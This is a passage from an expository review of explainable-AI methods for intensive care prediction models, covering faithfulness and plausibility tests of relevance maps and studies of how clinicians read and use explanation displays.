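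The methods may also measure different things. *Explainable Machine Learning Predictive Models for Surgical Site Infections* (2026), a surgical review, contrasts SHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one variable's values among patients and measures how much worse the model performs. SHAP might rank a rare but extreme result first for the one patient who has it, while permutation importance could rank it low because few patients have it. Many of the reviewed papers used the term "feature importance" for both without specifying which they had measured.

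The Brisbane hospital's alert system recorded which vital sign set off each alert, so Brankovic and colleagues could check whether the model's explanation ranked that vital sign first. Among correct predictions, it did in 48 percent of cases for the tree-based model with SHAP, 69 percent for the neural network with SHAP and 73 percent for the neural network with deep Taylor decomposition. Excluding cases where length of stay ranked first raised the figure to 75 to 80 percent for all three.

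This check compares explanations with what happened to the patient later, so it doesn't measure whether they are faithful to the model. If a model relied on length of stay, an explanation that correctly reported this would count as a mismatch. But a doctor who uses the top factor to guess which organ will fail needs that factor to match what happens later. The group argued that even an explanation that is right half the time could help someone who knows little about the patient. The later version of their paper, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they may help developers find faults in a model.

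### Treatments and tests that mark staff concern

The number of recorded vital signs appears in two of the Brisbane lists. Nurses take more readings when a patient worries them, so the count reflects some of their judgement. Including it may improve the model's prediction, but a doctor who has already talked to the nurse could give the same worry too much weight by considering it twice. The count would also no longer reflect nurses' concern if the hospital switched to automatic readings at fixed times.

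Treatments can be part of the outcome a model predicts as well as its inputs. In Yadav and Subbian's task, a patient with a lactate of 2.6 and an adequate blood pressure meets the definition of circulatory failure once staff start norepinephrine. A model can therefore score well partly by predicting when doctors will start the drug. The relevance map then highlights whatever prompts that decision, which may differ between hospitals.

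*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a systematic review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported explanations, and vasopressor exposure was among the factors they most often highlighted. Most of the studies gave one ranking of factors for all patients, and few connected it with treatment decisions or clinicians' behaviour. In surgery, *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (2026) reports a study of inflamed gallbladders in which 87.7 percent of patients with dying tissue had low potassium or sodium, against 48.1 percent of the others. The review cautions that this difference may reflect severity, treatment, local testing habits or the timing of the tests, and that SHAP cannot establish a cause.

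Leaving treatments out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because a map would then probably colour the woman's blood pressure at 20:00 as reassuring.

### Values that nobody measured

If software carries one lactate result forward through six hourly cells and each cell gets some relevance, the map shows a red band that looks like six hours of high lactate. If software instead fills a gap with the average patient's value, and the baseline is that same average, the cell gets zero relevance and looks the same as a cell with an ordinary result, even though nobody did the test.

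Other models mix the two approaches. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GARLIC*, present a neural network for intensive care data that fills gaps with

filled value = γ × last result + (1 − γ) × average

where γ is at most 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the hours pass. Suppose the woman's last lactate was 2.4, the average is 1.6 and γ has fallen to 0.5. The network then receives a lactate of 2.0. Relevance on that cell could reflect the last result, the average patient or the fact that nobody repeated the test, since the network also receives a marker for missing values. Wang and colleagues call relevance on unmeasured cells "ill-defined" and share it out evenly among the real measurements of the same variable. A result from 08:00 then gets as large a share as the one from 14:00, even if only the later one supplied the filled value.

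Written explanations can describe a missing test result as normal. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the reasons for expecting survival and for expecting death before it estimates the risk. For a 34-year-old man whose record contained no result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, the model wrote that his troponin values were "not elevated". Another language model checked 1,000 of these explanations and found that 1.3 percent cited a measurement or value that wasn't in the record.

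### Testing a map by removing inputs

Researchers usually test faithfulness by altering the inputs that a map marks as important. If the model relied on those inputs, its prediction should change more than when the same number of randomly chosen inputs are altered. Researchers can also keep only the marked inputs and check whether the prediction stays about the same.

The result depends on what replaces a removed value. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* uses three options: deleting the measurement, inserting the median of the training patients, or inserting the same patient's nearest measurement in time. If the median norepinephrine dose is zero, inserting it at 20:00 creates an unrealistic record in which the patient's blood pressure holds up for no visible reason. Inserting the nearest dose, perhaps 0.21 from an hour earlier, keeps the record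 realistic but hardly changes it. A variable that stays abnormal all day can therefore seem unimportant when the nearest measurement is used.

Removing many inputs at once causes a different error, which *TIMING* describes. Suppose one cell raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points and another lowers it by 10. Removing both leaves the prediction where it was, as if neither mattered. A method that found only weak factors, all pointing the same way, would beat one that found these two. *TIMING* proposes removing the cells one at a time, starting with the highest relevance, and adding up the size of every change:

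CPD = Σₖ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

CPD is the cumulative prediction difference. F gives the probability of each outcome, xₖ is the record after k removals, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute changes. The two cells in the example would score 0.4, because the probabilities of death and survival each change by 0.1 twice.

This measure reverses some rankings from the older test, which removes the top 10 percent of cells together and counts how many predictions stay the same. For predictions of death in MIMIC-III, an American intensive care database, the newer method ExtremalMask did better on the older test than both integrated gradients and *TIMING*'s method. On the new measure, ExtremalMask scored 0.204, integrated gradients 0.342 and *TIMING*'s method 0.366. *TIMING*'s lead over integrated gradients is small, since both scores varied by about 0.021. The same researchers also designed both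 the method and the measure.

Wang and colleagues removed half of the inputs and retrained their network on the rest. On one database, the AUROC was 0.864 with all inputs, 0.856 with the most relevant half, 0.747 with a random half and 0.711 with the least relevant half. This is good evidence that the relevance scores identify informative measurements, but weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, because a retrained network can learn to use inputs that the original did not use. It might also learn from the pattern of missing inputs, since the original network's scores determined which inputs remained.

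### Smoother maps and named patterns

Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks to fix relevance maps that jump over time. A mask assigns each cell in the record a number that sets how much of its value to keep. Software adjusts these numbers to hide as much of the record as possible while preserving the prediction, with a penalty for abrupt changes over time. DynaMask replaces hidden values with local averages or blurred values, while ExtremalMask learns the replacements. In both patients, the resulting maps were smooth and relevance rose as failure approached. But the penalty favors smooth maps, so their smoothness is weak evidence about the model.

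The island method in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* looks for recurring patterns instead of scoring each cell separately. It learns a dictionary of 1,280 patterns from a model's internal values for many patients. Each pattern combines a few variables with up to four stretches of time, called islands. A second step selects the islands that matter most to one patient's prediction, and a language model names the patterns. Some of the patterns linked with high mortality correspond to shock that requires vasopressors, so here too the relevance can come from a treatment.

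The researchers tested the method on five models that each made one prediction from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They measured faithfulness with the nearest-value replacement, and plausibility by how well relevance picked out the measurements that count as severe under SOFA, a standard score for organ failure. A plausibility of 0.5 is chance level, and higher values are better in both columns.

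| Method | Faithfulness, range over five models | Plausibility, range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal islands | 0.016–0.097 | 0.536–0.614 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.031–0.067 | 0.545–0.596 |
| WinIT | 0.020–0.032 | 0.565–0.621 |
| DynaMask | 0.012–0.034 | 0.493–0.510 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009–0.029 | 0.512–0.519 |
| Random choice | 0.002–0.007 | 0.502 |

The islands were the most faithful on four models, but on the fifth they scored lower than integrated gradients (0.016 versus 0.067). DynaMask scored lower than integrated gradients on all five, which counts against learned masks. However, the models were not making the five-minute predictions for which Yadav and Subbian recommend such masks.

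Four clinicians rated 30 of the island method's pattern names, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. For 50 cases, they also compared written explanations based on the islands with ones based on integrated gradients. The majority preferred the island explanations more often for reasoning in clinical concepts and for usefulness in deciding what to do, but the two were nearly tied on faithfulness. Much of the islands' advantage came from the pattern names, and they had no clear advantage without them. A language model wrote both kinds of explanation, and such a model can produce fluent medical prose from almost any input, so clinicians can't tell from the prose what the risk model computed.

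### Plausible maps and strange signs

Checking a relevance map against medical expectation tests only its plausibility. WinIT, which measures how predictions shift when a variable drops out for a stretch of time, was less faithful than integrated gradients on all five models but more plausible on four of them. Someone who chose between the two methods by whether the red cells made medical sense would usually have picked the less faithful one.

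A map can also look wrong and still be faithful to the model. Jang and colleagues applied integrated gradients to STraTS, a neural network for irregular hospital data, and found that several values counted in the opposite direction to what a clinician would expect. In a patient who survived, a Glasgow Coma Scale of 15, the best possible, counted towards death, and a low bicarbonate of 19, a possible sign of acid building up in the blood, counted towards survival. In a patient who died, a very high white cell count of 23.3 counted towards survival, as did early blood urea nitrogen values of 98 to 99, which are far above normal and suggest failing kidneys.

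Jang and colleagues present these signs as a weakness of the explanations. The early urea result may have a simpler cause, as with the blue cell in the lactate example, because a model that responds to change can give a high starting value a negative score. The other signs could come from the baseline, correlated measurements or something odd that STraTS actually learned. A researcher would have to change the values and watch the prediction to find out.

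*TRIAGE* replaces the map with two short written cases, one for survival and one for death. Its design addresses a problem with language models that explain before they answer. In a trial on 3,228 patients, one such model's confidence in its answers never fell below 0.9998, which made its risk scores useless for ranking patients. *TRIAGE* instead calculates risk from the probability the model assigns to each outcome right after the two cases, before it writes a verdict.

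For 1,000 patients, the researchers erased the measurements cited in the written argument for the predicted outcome and ran the model again. Agreement with the original predictions fell steadily as they erased more, and ended below chance. Erasing the same number of random values made almost no difference. The cited measurements clearly matter to the prediction, but they may matter to any good model. The test doesn't show that the model reached its prediction through the written argument.

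Two clinicians then rated explanations for 30 patients on a scale from 1 to 5. Average helpfulness was 4.55 for *TRIAGE*, 3.93 for a version that gave only one side, and 2.48 for integrated gradients turned into text. The clinicians hardly agreed on which explanations were medically correct (agreement coefficient 0.11, where 1 is perfect), and one of them gave 87.5 percent of the explanations the top mark for correctness. GPT-5.1, a general language model without special training for the task, had the highest average helpfulness, 4.73, although only one of the two clinicians favoured it over *TRIAGE*. Its risk estimates were much worse than those of *TRIAGE*, with an average precision of 0.49 against 0.59.

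## How well clinicians read the displays

A doctor has to be able to read a relevance map before she can compare it with what she knows about a patient. In 2026, three groups published studies of how well clinicians read such displays. One surveyed clinicians online about displays of intubation risk, another asked nurses and physicians about explanations of a deterioration score, and a third showed intensive care staff an interface for ventilator settings. The intubation and deterioration displays had a time axis, but most of the ventilator displays did not.

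### Three displays of intubation risk

Patients who cannot breathe well enough on their own may need intubation, in which a doctor passes a tube into the windpipe and connects it to a ventilator. In *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate the probability that an intensive care patient will need intubation within the next hour. The model uses the past six hours of data on ten variables that clinicians chose, so a map for one patient has 60 cells, compared with 1,056 in *ISeeU*.

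The data came from 4,608 adults in MIMIC-III, with two patients who didn't need intubation for every one who did. In a real unit, far fewer than a third of patients need intubation within the next hour, so a larger share of alarms would be false than in this sample. Of the seven kinds of model tested, a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, did best, with an AUROC of 0.94. The neural networks were only slightly worse.

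The group used SHAP to calculate the relevance scores. Across all patients, the most influential input was the current oxygen concentration in the air the patient breathed, followed by heart rate and earlier values of oxygen and breathing rate. Staff set the oxygen concentration, so it partly reflects how worried they already are, as the norepinephrine dose does.

Standard SHAP charts are static and show trends poorly, so Xian and colleagues designed three versions that include time. The force plot lines up the contributions end to end, with some raising the risk from its average and others lowering it. The bar chart shows the importance of the variables over time. The heatmap is a relevance map that also shows the measured values. For the woman with pneumonia, a single heatmap row could show that her oxygen rose from 28 to 45 percent and how much each value added to the risk. With the force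 plot or the bar chart, the doctor would have to combine the trend and the relevance mentally.

The group recruited clinicians through Prolific, an online survey panel, and kept 206 of 217 responses. Participants answered seven multiple-choice comprehension questions, rated the formats and chose a favourite.

| Format | Correct answers | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
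| Heatmap | 76% | about 55% |

Participants made the most mistakes with the heatmap, giving wrong answers three times as often as with the force plot, but more than half still preferred the heatmap. They also rated it highest for usefulness, ease of use and intention to use, with averages close to 3.8.

The gap in comprehension may partly reflect how hard the questions were. The overall average was 78 percent, but it would have been 86 percent if each format had counted equally. Most of the seven questions therefore probably concerned the heatmap, and the scores for the other two formats may each depend on only one or two questions. With 206 people, a 14-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be due to harder questions. A fair comparison would use the same questions for all three formats, such as which hour's breathing rate raised the risk most.

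Xian and colleagues attribute the preference to cognitive fit, the idea that a display works best when its form matches the task. Clinicians reason from trends, and the heatmap shows the trend and the relevance together. The ratings are consistent with this explanation. But the group also concludes that the match makes the model easier to interpret, and the comprehension scores are evidence of the opposite, at least for people new to the display. Practice might remove the disadvantage, but researchers would have to retest the same clinicians after some weeks of use to find out.

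### Why people may prefer a display they misread

Colour may be one reason. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), medical experts classified research documents while a display marked the words to which a model had given the most weight. They preferred coloured backgrounds to bars of varying length, which are more precise but took more effort to read. Heatmaps also use colour, so a doctor can see that the norepinephrine row is redder than the urine row, but not whether it added twice as much to the risk or five times as much. The experts in the study generally found the word weights unhelpful, though this varied with the display and the type of document. They found the model's predicted probability helpful in every version of the display.

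Clinicians may also approve of a chart because it agrees with them. Cardiovascular staff in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked the colours and quick overview of SHAP charts, and many felt that the explanations matched their clinical experience. Part of their approval came from this plausibility, which clinicians can judge without knowing what the scores measure. Several were confused at first by the axis labels and units, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared this up. Some wanted the chart to include normal ranges and a more dynamic view of measurements over time.

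Familiarity also matters. In *Clinicians' Interpretation and Preferences for Survival Data Visualisation* (2025), 59 percent of respondents chose the Kaplan–Meier plot, the standard curve showing how many patients are still alive over time, as the most useful for clinical work. Only 6 percent chose a newer plot of average remaining life. After a lesson on the plots, the people with the lowest starting scores generally improved the most. This suggests that early difficulty with a chart need not last, although low scorers also have the most room to improve. Familiarity can hardly explain why clinicians preferred the heatmap to the bar chart, since most must have seen bar charts far more often.

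*Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons* (2025), a test of health-risk charts outside critical care, found that people estimated values more accurately from grids of small icons than from bars, but this did not automatically improve their decisions.

### Counterfactuals and rules

Brown and colleagues compared relevance scores from integrated gradients with counterfactual and rule-based explanations of their model, which predicts deterioration in ward patients. The counterfactual and rule-based methods both need a threshold that separates high risk from lower risk, which the group set at the 95th percentile of predicted risk.

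A counterfactual explanation is an altered record X′ that the model would no longer rate as high-risk. The group used a method called CoMTE, which replaces whole rows of the patient's matrix with another patient's values and searches for

the fewest replaced rows such that f(X′) < τ

The replacements came from 100 random training patients. In one example, lower heart and breathing rates, less oxygen and a higher systolic pressure together brought the patient below the threshold.

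A tired reader could mistake "less oxygen" for advice to give this patient less, when the altered record describes someone who needs less. Replacing only some rows can also create an unlikely patient, as can a faithfulness test that removes the norepinephrine dose but leaves the blood pressure unchanged.

A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to keep the prediction high, almost regardless of the other values. If X′ is now a randomly altered record that still meets conditions C₁ to Cₙ, then

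P( f(X′) ≥ τ | C₁, …, Cₙ ) ≈ 1

The group generated the rules with a method called Anchors. One rule required a lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and, at 25.8 hours, an oxygen concentration above 21 percent, a breathing rate above 20 and a heart rate above 92. Ordinary air contains 21 percent oxygen, so anyone on extra oxygen meets that condition. A lactate of 1.5 is normal, and few doctors would worry about a heart rate of 93. These limits mark the range over which the model's prediction holds, not thresholds for danger. Patients who don't meet the conditions can also be at high risk, because the rule covers only one way of being at high risk.

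### What 39 nurses and physicians reported

Brown and colleagues surveyed nurses and physicians in critical care and hospital medicine at two American university health systems. Of the 62 who started, 39 finished, taking 48 minutes on average. They included 21 nurses, 11 physicians in training and 6 senior physicians. The 23 who did not finish may have cared less about explanations, so the results may be somewhat too favourable.

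Each participant assessed five synthetic cases. The group created them by altering some values in real high-risk records from the model's training data to raise the risk further, and a physician checked that the results were realistic. Participants first saw a table of 13 of the model's 55 variables and ranked the five that most clearly indicated high risk. They then saw the three explanations in random order and could change their ranking after each. The relevance scores appeared as red bars on line charts of the measurements, so participants could see values and relevance together, as in Xian and colleagues' heatmap.

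After each explanation, participants rated their agreement with statements about it on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Average result | Relevance scores | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Explanation increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Participant understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
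| Variables ranked differently afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Purely positive comments | 15 of 24 | 4 of 23 | 5 of 25 |

Participants tended to agree that every type of explanation helped, but no average rating reached 1 ("I agree somewhat"). Relevance scores did best on every measure. Their lead in the ratings was between 0.17 and 0.23 points after adjustment for the case, the order of the explanations and differences between participants. When participants rated each type in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant, and participants said they understood rules almost as well as relevance scores (0.82 against 0.85).

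The ranking task is the only measure in the table that does not depend on participants' opinions of the explanations. On average, each explanation changed the rank of 0.68 variables, with a standard deviation of 1.30, so most explanations probably changed nothing. No group ranked the variables again without an explanation, so some changes may have come from a second look at the patient. The relevance display also showed more variables than the counterfactuals did, usually five to seven compared with three to five, which gave participants more chances to notice something. Since the task had no correct answer, a new ranking could be better or worse.

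Physicians considered explanations more important than nurses did. Nurses' average rating was 1.0 both before and after the cases, while physicians' rose from 1.50 to 1.89, close to the maximum. Brown and colleagues suspect that physicians can use explanations when they diagnose and plan treatment, whereas nurses more often follow protocols, but the survey didn't test this. Trust, understanding and re-ranking did not differ significantly between the professions, though with only 39 participants the survey could have missed a modest difference.

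Most participants wanted less on the screen. Thirty of the 39 preferred to see only the few most important variables, and 32 of 38 preferred short rules. The group recommends showing several types of explanation together because 18 participants wanted this, but most did not ask for it. Relevance scores may appeal to clinicians partly because they are quick to read. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, two clinicians who thought aloud about predictions of hospital admission spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP charts and more than 30 seconds on explanations from another method, AraucanaXAI. The shorter time could mean that the SHAP charts were clear or that the clinicians only skimmed them.

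Brown and colleagues conclude that explanations can improve decisions, but the survey recorded no treatment decisions and included no case designed with a wrong prediction. Every patient was meant to look high-risk, and participants knew the model had flagged each one, so more trust was reasonable. The same red bars might have raised trust in a false alarm just as much. Participants also rated their own understanding, which is risky evidence because clinicians in one survey rated the heatmap they misread most as the easiest to use.

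### Readable explanations of ventilator settings

Clinicians can understand an explanation without finding it useful. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) tried out designs for a system that recommends ventilator settings, such as the size and number of breaths. The system is part of IntelliLung, an EU-funded project, and would run on a tablet beside the ventilator. Four resident physicians and four nurses at a German university hospital discussed the designs in separate groups. The physicians had taken part in earlier stages of the project, and each nurse had at least nine years of experience in intensive care.

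The main screen shows how certain the system is, with a traffic light and a percentage, and warns of unusual input values. A more detailed second screen includes a bar chart of feature importance, which shows how strongly each input influenced the recommendation. Both groups correctly described what the chart showed, identified the input with an importance of 80 percent and found the button for displaying more inputs. However, each group of four gave one joint answer, so a correct answer may reflect only one member's understanding.

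The clinicians' doubts were about how to use the information. One physician wrote, "Which consequences should be drawn?" The nurses found the chart easy to understand but suspected they would not use it in daily work, and most rated it unsuitable for that. Their objection is sensible. If oxygen saturation had an importance of 80 percent for a recommended breath size, a nurse would know what the system had responded to, but not whether that breath size suited the patient. Most of the physicians rated the chart as suitable, perhaps partly because they had helped to develop the system. The designs used invented data without a patient case, so nobody had to accept or reject a recommendation for a particular person.

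Jung and colleagues also offered a heatmap of feature importance over time, an idea taken from *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023). Both groups preferred the simple bar chart of the top seven inputs, and the physicians thought the heatmap better suited to research. This differs from the result of the intubation survey by Xian and colleagues, but the two heatmaps show different things. In the ventilator heatmap, each column is a past recommendation and the cells show only importance. A doctor could see that oxygen saturation had become more important since the morning, but not whether it had fallen. Clinicians in the intubation survey may have liked having the measurements on the map more than the map itself. Bienefeld and colleagues, who worked with 112 developers and clinicians, found that clinicians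 wanted explanations to be clinically plausible, while developers wanted to interpret the model.

The physicians reacted most strongly to rules. Three of the four found the example easy to understand, and the fourth gave no answer, but all four rated it unsuitable for clinical work. They feared a short rule would make the system look simpler than it was, and that inexperienced colleagues would learn medical relationships that nobody had validated. One called it "False security." A new doctor could easily remember the rule about a lactate above 1.4, for example, as a warning limit. After these objections, Jung and colleagues didn't show the rules to the nurses.

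Another display listed the inputs that were available when the system made its recommendation. The physicians chose the most detailed version, which gave each value and the time of its measurement, because they wanted to decide for themselves whether a value was out of date. With such a list, a doctor could see that a lactate result was six hours old. A relevance map can hide this when software carries the last result forward. The nurses chose the shortest version, without values or times. Jung and colleagues propose showing little at first and giving details on request. They also warn against putting anything essential only in those details, because the nurses probably wouldn't open them.

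### From reading a chart to judging a patient

Clinicians in the intubation survey answered most questions about displays over time correctly, and the ventilator groups could find the most important input on a simple chart. These results are useful evidence that clinicians can read the displays, but reading a value off a chart is a basic task. A doctor may correctly name the reddest cell and still mistake a pale blue lactate for a reassuring result. None of the three studies measured whether clinicians judged a patient's trajectory more accurately with the displays.

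Such a test could show clinicians a patient's record up to 20:00 and ask whether she will need more support, less or the same by morning. One group would see plain charts of the measurements, and another the same charts with relevance scores. The answers would be hard to score because the outcome also depends on overnight treatment. A doctor who correctly expected her to get worse on her current antibiotics might seem wrong if the night team changed them and she recovered.

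The closest comparison comes from kidney medicine and obstetrics. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare, which draws a patient's risk as a curve over successive visits, in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. Users can add individual measurements to the chart, with larger markers for the more important ones. Sixteen clinicians each judged five cases with AICare and five from a plain summary of the record. They rated the risk curve the most useful feature, but several found the chart "messy", too narrow or overwhelming when it showed multiple measurements at once.

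Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for eight of the participants, who estimated whether patients on long-term dialysis would die within a year. They were correct in 29 of 40 judgements (72.5 percent) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5 percent) without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). With AICare, accuracy rose from 56 to 80 percent among the five senior clinicians but fell from 73 to 60 percent among the three junior ones. These groups are too small to show whether experience explains the difference.

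Even a large improvement would have been hard to attribute to the importance markers, because AICare also supplied a risk estimate, interactive charts and a summary by a language model, none of which the plain record had. The model alone was right in eight of the ten cases, so a clinician who copied its answers would have done better than the eight participants did on average with its help. Across all sixteen clinicians, AICare increased confidence and reduced the mental effort they reported, but the accuracy results do not clearly justify the extra confidence.

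## How explanations enter reasoning about a patient

A doctor has usually formed a view of the patient before she opens a relevance map. To learn how explanations affect that view, researchers have listened to intensive care staff reasoning aloud with explanations on the screen, and have interviewed others about conflicting explanations. The explanations in these studies were static lists and charts, shown with the patient's ordinary measurements. None was a relevance map over time.

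### The patient's story

For *Critical care physician cognitive task analysis*, Fackler, Watts and colleagues (2009) followed rounds and interviewed staff in two university hospital intensive care units. The teams combined history, test results and observations into what they called the patient's story, an account of what had caused what. Some cases match a familiar picture at once, such as the asthma patient who sits upright, sweats and answers in single words. More often, the team had to piece together fragments whose meaning depended on the rest of the case. For example, a blood pressure of 80/40 means something different in a patient with respiratory failure than in one with heart failure and long-standing hypertension.

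A story also leads clinicians to expect a certain course, and findings that don't fit can reveal a mistake in the story. In the morning, the team treating the 67-year-old woman's pneumonia might have expected antibiotics and a litre of fluid to lower her norepinephrine dose by evening. The rising dose contradicts that expectation. A doctor who starts a shift at 20:00 without hearing the morning's story may see only an acceptable blood pressure.

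Clinicians can easily lose a patient's story. Fackler and colleagues found that no single record, and often no single person, held the whole story, and that handovers often followed checklists that may have left out its essence. A doctor in Bristol told Clark and colleagues that it is hard to come back to the ward and work out a long-stay patient's current problem. Another doctor goes through the charts counting problems by organ system, and suggested that software could flag a patient as held up by "brain and cardiovascular". A relevance map lists variables, so clinicians have to group them by organ system themselves.

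Sivaraman and colleagues joined six teams on morning rounds in four American hospitals for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. A team of four to ten people typically saw five to ten patients in two hours. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient's course and proposed a plan, the group discussed it, and a senior clinician approved it. Some decisions were nearly automatic, such as starting antibiotics and fluids at the first suspicion of sepsis. Others varied with who was in charge, especially how much fluid to give and when to withdraw support. A clinician in one specialised unit called it "an evidence-free zone".

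Teams had particular reason to revise their view of a patient who failed to improve. When a patient still needed vasopressors after several days, one physician would begin to wonder whether the team had missed a source of infection or whether the shock had another cause. This physician wanted software that could interrupt habitual thinking at such moments and make the team pause.

### Treatment as a test

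The clinicians often tried a small treatment and watched its effect instead of voicing uncertainty. In sepsis, the usual treatment for this is a fluid bolus, which *How I personalize fluid therapy in septic shock?* describes as a few hundred millilitres given into a vein over a few minutes, with inconsistent and short-lived effects. According to *A Novel Approach to Early Personalized Hemodynamic Resuscitation*, only about half of patients respond to fluid, and the others risk getting too much. It is therefore well worth knowing how a patient responds to a small dose before giving a large one.

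For the woman at 20:00, the team might give 250 mL of fluid and watch her response. If her blood pressure rises and the nurse can reduce the norepinephrine, more fluid may help. If her pressure doesn't rise and she needs still more oxygen, the team stops giving fluid and has more reason to consider a diuretic. The team would also consider the litre she received at 09:00. *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management* (Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 550 American critical care clinicians and found that the volume already given guided their decisions about fluid and vasopressors more than breathing or the lactate trend did.

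A relevance map fits awkwardly with this reasoning. At 20:30 it would colour the new blood pressure like any other reading, although for the team that value answers a question they had just asked. A risk score can fit better. In the second part of Sivaraman and colleagues' work, one doctor read that a patient was as likely as not to need vasopressors, said the patient seemed to be "declaring herself", and proposed giving 250 to 500 mL of fluid rapidly to see how she responded.

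### Eight kinds of information

That second part was a think-aloud study with 25 fellows, doctors who have finished general training and are specialising. Each planned the next four hours of treatment for four real patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the American intensive care database. The researchers deliberately chose complicated cases. For each patient, the fellows could see 56 measurements and treatments with their histories, plus a short written account. For three of the patients, they also had one of seven AI displays.

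All the displays used one neural network, which the group had trained on data from about 15,000 patients with suspected sepsis. For a new patient, the network finds the 100 most similar patient records, and the display shows information about them. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the displayed information into eight kinds and noted how each affected the doctors' thinking.

| Information | What it told the doctor | Typical effect on reasoning |
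|---|---|---|
| Consistent features | What the patient had most in common with the 100 | None observed |
| Unusual features | Where the patient differed most from the 100 | A search for signs that would settle a contradiction |
| Risk score | How many of the 100 died or later received vasopressors | High or low scores confirmed a plan; middling ones led to a test |
| Risk under a given plan | Whether those who received that treatment fared differently | A choice between two plans, or doubts about the first |
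| Frequency of an action | How many of the 100 received that treatment | Reassurance if common, second thoughts if rare |
| Consensus | Whether more than 60 percent received the same treatment | A push towards the majority's choice |
| Mention of a plan | That a treatment was an option | The doctor considered it |
| Recommended plan | Which treatment looked best | Acceptance, adjustment or a reasoned refusal |

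A display could prompt doctors to consider a treatment just by mentioning it. One patient, a man in his seventies, was on several vasopressors and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of too much fluid. Every display for him mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered a diuretic and nine of them gave it. Only one of the six who saw no display considered it. The comparison group was small, but one doctor who saw a display said that diuretics might not have come to mind otherwise.

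One of the Bristol doctors worried about the opposite effect, that a system listing three options might keep a doctor from thinking of a fourth. The American result makes that worry more credible, because if people consider what is on the screen, they may think less about what it omits. A relevance map names no treatments, but it highlights some problems and shows others faintly or not at all.

### A flag for past valve disease

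Another patient, whom the researchers called Deborah, was in her sixties and eight hours into her stay. The main question was how much fluid to give her. For five of the doctors, the display marked a history of heart valve disease as unusual compared with similar patients.

The flag gave the doctors a reason to hold back on fluids. A heart with a bad valve may not be able to pump the extra fluid onwards, and the fluid then collects in the lungs. But the flag conflicted with the written account, in which her latest ultrasound had shown no valve disease.

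Four of the five spent extra time on this, looking through her record for other signs of how well her heart was working. They decided that the valve problem was in the past and that she could take more fluid. "I'm getting less of a sense of heart failure," one said. Doctors with other displays were often more cautious, and none of the six without a display gave her more than a litre.

The flag thus led the doctors to do the opposite of what it seemed to advise. It prompted them to check the ultrasound and other signs in the record, and these settled the decision. Without those findings, the same flag might well have led them to give less fluid. It is also uncertain whether the bolder decision was better, since nobody can know how Deborah would have done with more or less fluid than she received.

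It also mattered that the flag was a fact about the patient. Her history was in the record, so the doctors could verify it without understanding the network. A doctor can check the measurement behind a red cell on a relevance map, but not whether the cell accurately shows how much that measurement influenced the model's output.

### Typical features and the timing of a prompt

The same display listed up to three features that the patient shared with similar cases, but Sivaraman and colleagues did not see these affect anyone's reasoning. They attribute this to doctors concentrating on what is unusual about a case. This seems plausible, since a specialist in training gains little from learning that a patient with sepsis resembles others with sepsis.

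The finding rests on only about a dozen decisions. The unusual features always appeared alongside the shared ones and may have drawn attention away from them, and thinking aloud captures only what people say. Still, the finding suggests a problem for relevance maps. In a patient with septic shock, the reddest rows will often be norepinephrine and lactate, which the staff have been watching all day. A baseline made from similar patients would show what sets this patient apart, but the map would then show little about why the risk is high.

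Doctors also cared about when they were shown an unusual feature. One wanted to look through the record first and form an impression without help. Another, whose display had flagged a patient's heart rate, would treat her like anyone else at first and think harder about the heart rate only if she failed to improve. By this reasoning, the best time to flag rising norepinephrine in the woman with pneumonia is the evening, when her treatment isn't working as expected and the doctor has already examined her.

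A prompt can also set off reasoning that goes wrong, because an experienced doctor can think of a mechanism for almost any result, including one that the data don't support. One doctor was surprised when a display gave the best outlook to similar patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors. The doctor soon reasoned that propofol, a sedative for ventilated patients, can slow the heart and lower blood pressure, so the sepsis might be milder than it looked. The idea was worth considering, but another possible explanation is that doctors tend to stop treatment in patients who are recovering anyway. Several other doctors also found new arguments for a recommendation that surprised them and ended up following it.

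The researchers had told the doctors that experts had validated the system and that it was generally accurate but could make mistakes. This may have encouraged the doctors to look for sense in its output.

### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Treatment advice is harder to explain usefully, because the doctor has to decide whether to follow it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave such advice to 24 intensive care clinicians: 15 senior physicians, three fellows and six advanced practice providers, who are not physicians but make many of the same decisions.

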